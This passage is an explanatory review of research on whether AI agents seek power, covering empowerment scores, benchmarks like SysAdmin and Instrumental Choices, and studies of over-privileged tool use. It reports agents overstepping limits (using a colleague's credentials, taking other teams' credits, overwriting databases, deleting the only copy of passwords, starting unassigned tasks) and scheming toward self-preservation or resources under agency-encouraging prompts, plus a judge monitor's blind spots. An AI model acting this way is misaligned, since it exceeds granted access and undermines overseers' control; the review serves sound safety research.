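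The reward in these comparisons is discounted, so a slow success counts for less than a quick one. This matters for the forum tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

The model that solved the most tasks had the least effective empowerment of the three. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on the forum tasks but scored about as high on effective empowerment as o3 and GPT-4o-mini. This was partly because it left the test site for outside pages, often the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. In a separate test of customer service for a retailer, the smallest models had the highest empowerment scores because they invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

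Song and colleagues also looked for the moments at which influence jumps. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so that an agent had to find a page of passwords and sign in before starting its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True values cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate.)

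A monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent gains access that nobody had thought to list in advance. But the agents needed the login for their task, and the standard instructions gave them the address of the password page. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

### Why competence is not convergence

Effective empowerment measures the influence an agent exerts, so an agent that amassed a fortune and never used it could score zero. The convergence claim is about potential empowerment, so testing it would require checking whether agents move to states that offer more options than the ones they left. Song and colleagues calculated the maximum possible influence in their games, but they used it to show that agents realise a smaller share of that maximum as the games get harder.

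Their measure also rises when different goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent in a hall with four exits is given the goal of leaving by one of them, chosen at random for each run. Over many runs, a competent agent uses each exit equally often, so its choice transmits 2 bits. If every goal led it to the same exit, its choice would transmit 0 bits. Song and colleagues pooled runs with different goals, so a high score may partly reflect how much an agent's behaviour depends on its goal, which is the opposite of convergence. An agent that chose exits at random would also transmit 2 bits, though it would reach its goal only a quarter of the time.

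A third factor, such as memory, could also explain the correlation. An agent that forgets its last move may walk in circles, which reduces both its influence and its reward. Giving it a memory improves both, even if it never gathers options before pursuing its goal. Song and colleagues cite a theorem by Myers and colleagues as the reason to expect a link between effective empowerment and reward, but the theorem's proof contains an invalid step.

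### Taking more than the task needs

Other researchers have asked whether agents acquire more access or resources than their task requires. MACHIAVELLI, an early benchmark from 2023, scored agents on the power they gained in text games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark's power measure as a sum of physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. This sum cannot distinguish an agent that takes more than it needs from one whose story requires it to get rich. Recent tests therefore compare what an agent acquires with what its task requires.

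*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and had them work through ten tasks in a row. A judge model looked for attempts to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what a task required. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of upheld flags, at 5.6%, partly because it kept starting later tasks before anyone had assigned them. The other six were all below 1.6%.

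Threatening to terminate models that failed too many tests did not raise the rate. The judge could recognise blatant cases, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the instructions told a model to expand its privileges. However, Azarm and colleagues had tuned it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice, so the true rate may be higher than 1.4%.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, offered ten models a specific shortcut in each of seven office-like tasks. For example, an agent whose team had run out of cloud credits could apply for more or take some from another team. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. The circumstances mattered a great deal:

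| Official route | Shortcut | Runs in which agents took it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Forbidden but useful | 4 of 210 |
| Open | Permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Open | Permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |
| Blocked | Forbidden but useful | 37 of 210 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to convergence. When the shortcut did nothing for the task, agents almost never took it, even though they were allowed to. An agent that valued extra credits or access for the options they bring would still have had a reason to take it. These agents seem to take what helps with their current task, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

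Agents use extra access much more often when nothing forbids it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 tasks, each with six tools that could all do the job. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent could use the ordinary personnel system or overwrite the company database directly. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error. The share of tasks in which agents used a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%.

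Most of this use of high-privilege tools appears to be a response to tool failure. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found that Qwen3-8B chose a high-privilege tool in 8% of them when no tool failed and in 57% when the ordinary tools failed at the first attempt.

They also tried labelling each tool with its level of privilege and telling agents to use as little as possible. With both measures, the share of tasks in which the model Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one fell from 18% to under 2%. But it still used a high-privilege tool at some point in 57% of tasks, down from 87%, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

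Stating the limits of a task has a larger effect on coding agents. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never overstepped in a set of scenarios that spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of them when that statement was removed. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding products made changes outside their task in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 cases, and in none after the researchers added a statement of scope. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, used training to cut a small model's excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%.

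Prompts can also make scheming more common. Elstner, summarising experiments on agents with opportunities to preserve themselves or acquire resources, reports near-zero rates of scheming by default but high rates under prompts designed to encourage agency.

The most realistic test uses recordings of real coding sessions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 sessions partway through and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent's own credentials failed and a colleague's were in a nearby file. The three models they tested, all from 2026, used the colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of sessions.

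Very little of this overreach increases the agent's empowerment. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, an agent asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of some passwords, which left it with fewer options. An agent that overwrites a database to change one entry uses a lot of power but may not gain any. Low rates are also weak evidence against convergence, because developers train these models to respect limits, and a model that cares about staying within its instructions does not have a randomly drawn goal.

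### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give the same agent hundreds of different goals in one environment, such as a simulated company or a large survival game. Some goals should require a lot of resources and others almost none, like keeping one file unchanged. The researchers would have to publish the reward prior from which they drew the goals, and choose the variables for the empowerment score before seeing any results. Ideally, they would test the model both before and after its developers trained it to respect limits.

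They would also need to score potential empowerment separately from the agent's behaviour. One way is to save a copy of each state the agent visits and run a second agent from that copy to find out how many distinguishable futures the state offers, as Ji and colleagues' skill policy does.

Researchers also need to measure the planning horizon, because a language model has no discount rate they can look up and may not plan far ahead even when given a long time limit. They could offer it a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and vary the deadline from ten steps to several thousand. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 turns per task and suggest that convergence may take days or weeks to appear.

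Each agent's path would then need to be compared with two others. The first is the most efficient successful route to the goal, which shows how much empowerment the task requires, so only gains beyond that would count as extra. The second is the path of an empowerment maximiser, scored on the same variables, which shows what full convergence would look like. If agents with different goals share only their first steps with the maximiser, their empowerment should rise and then fall as they commit to those goals. If the convergence claim holds for whole plans, they should follow the maximiser to the end, and more closely as the horizon grows.

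The environment should also contain options that serve none of the goals, like the useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Only an agent that values power for its own sake would have a reason to collect them.
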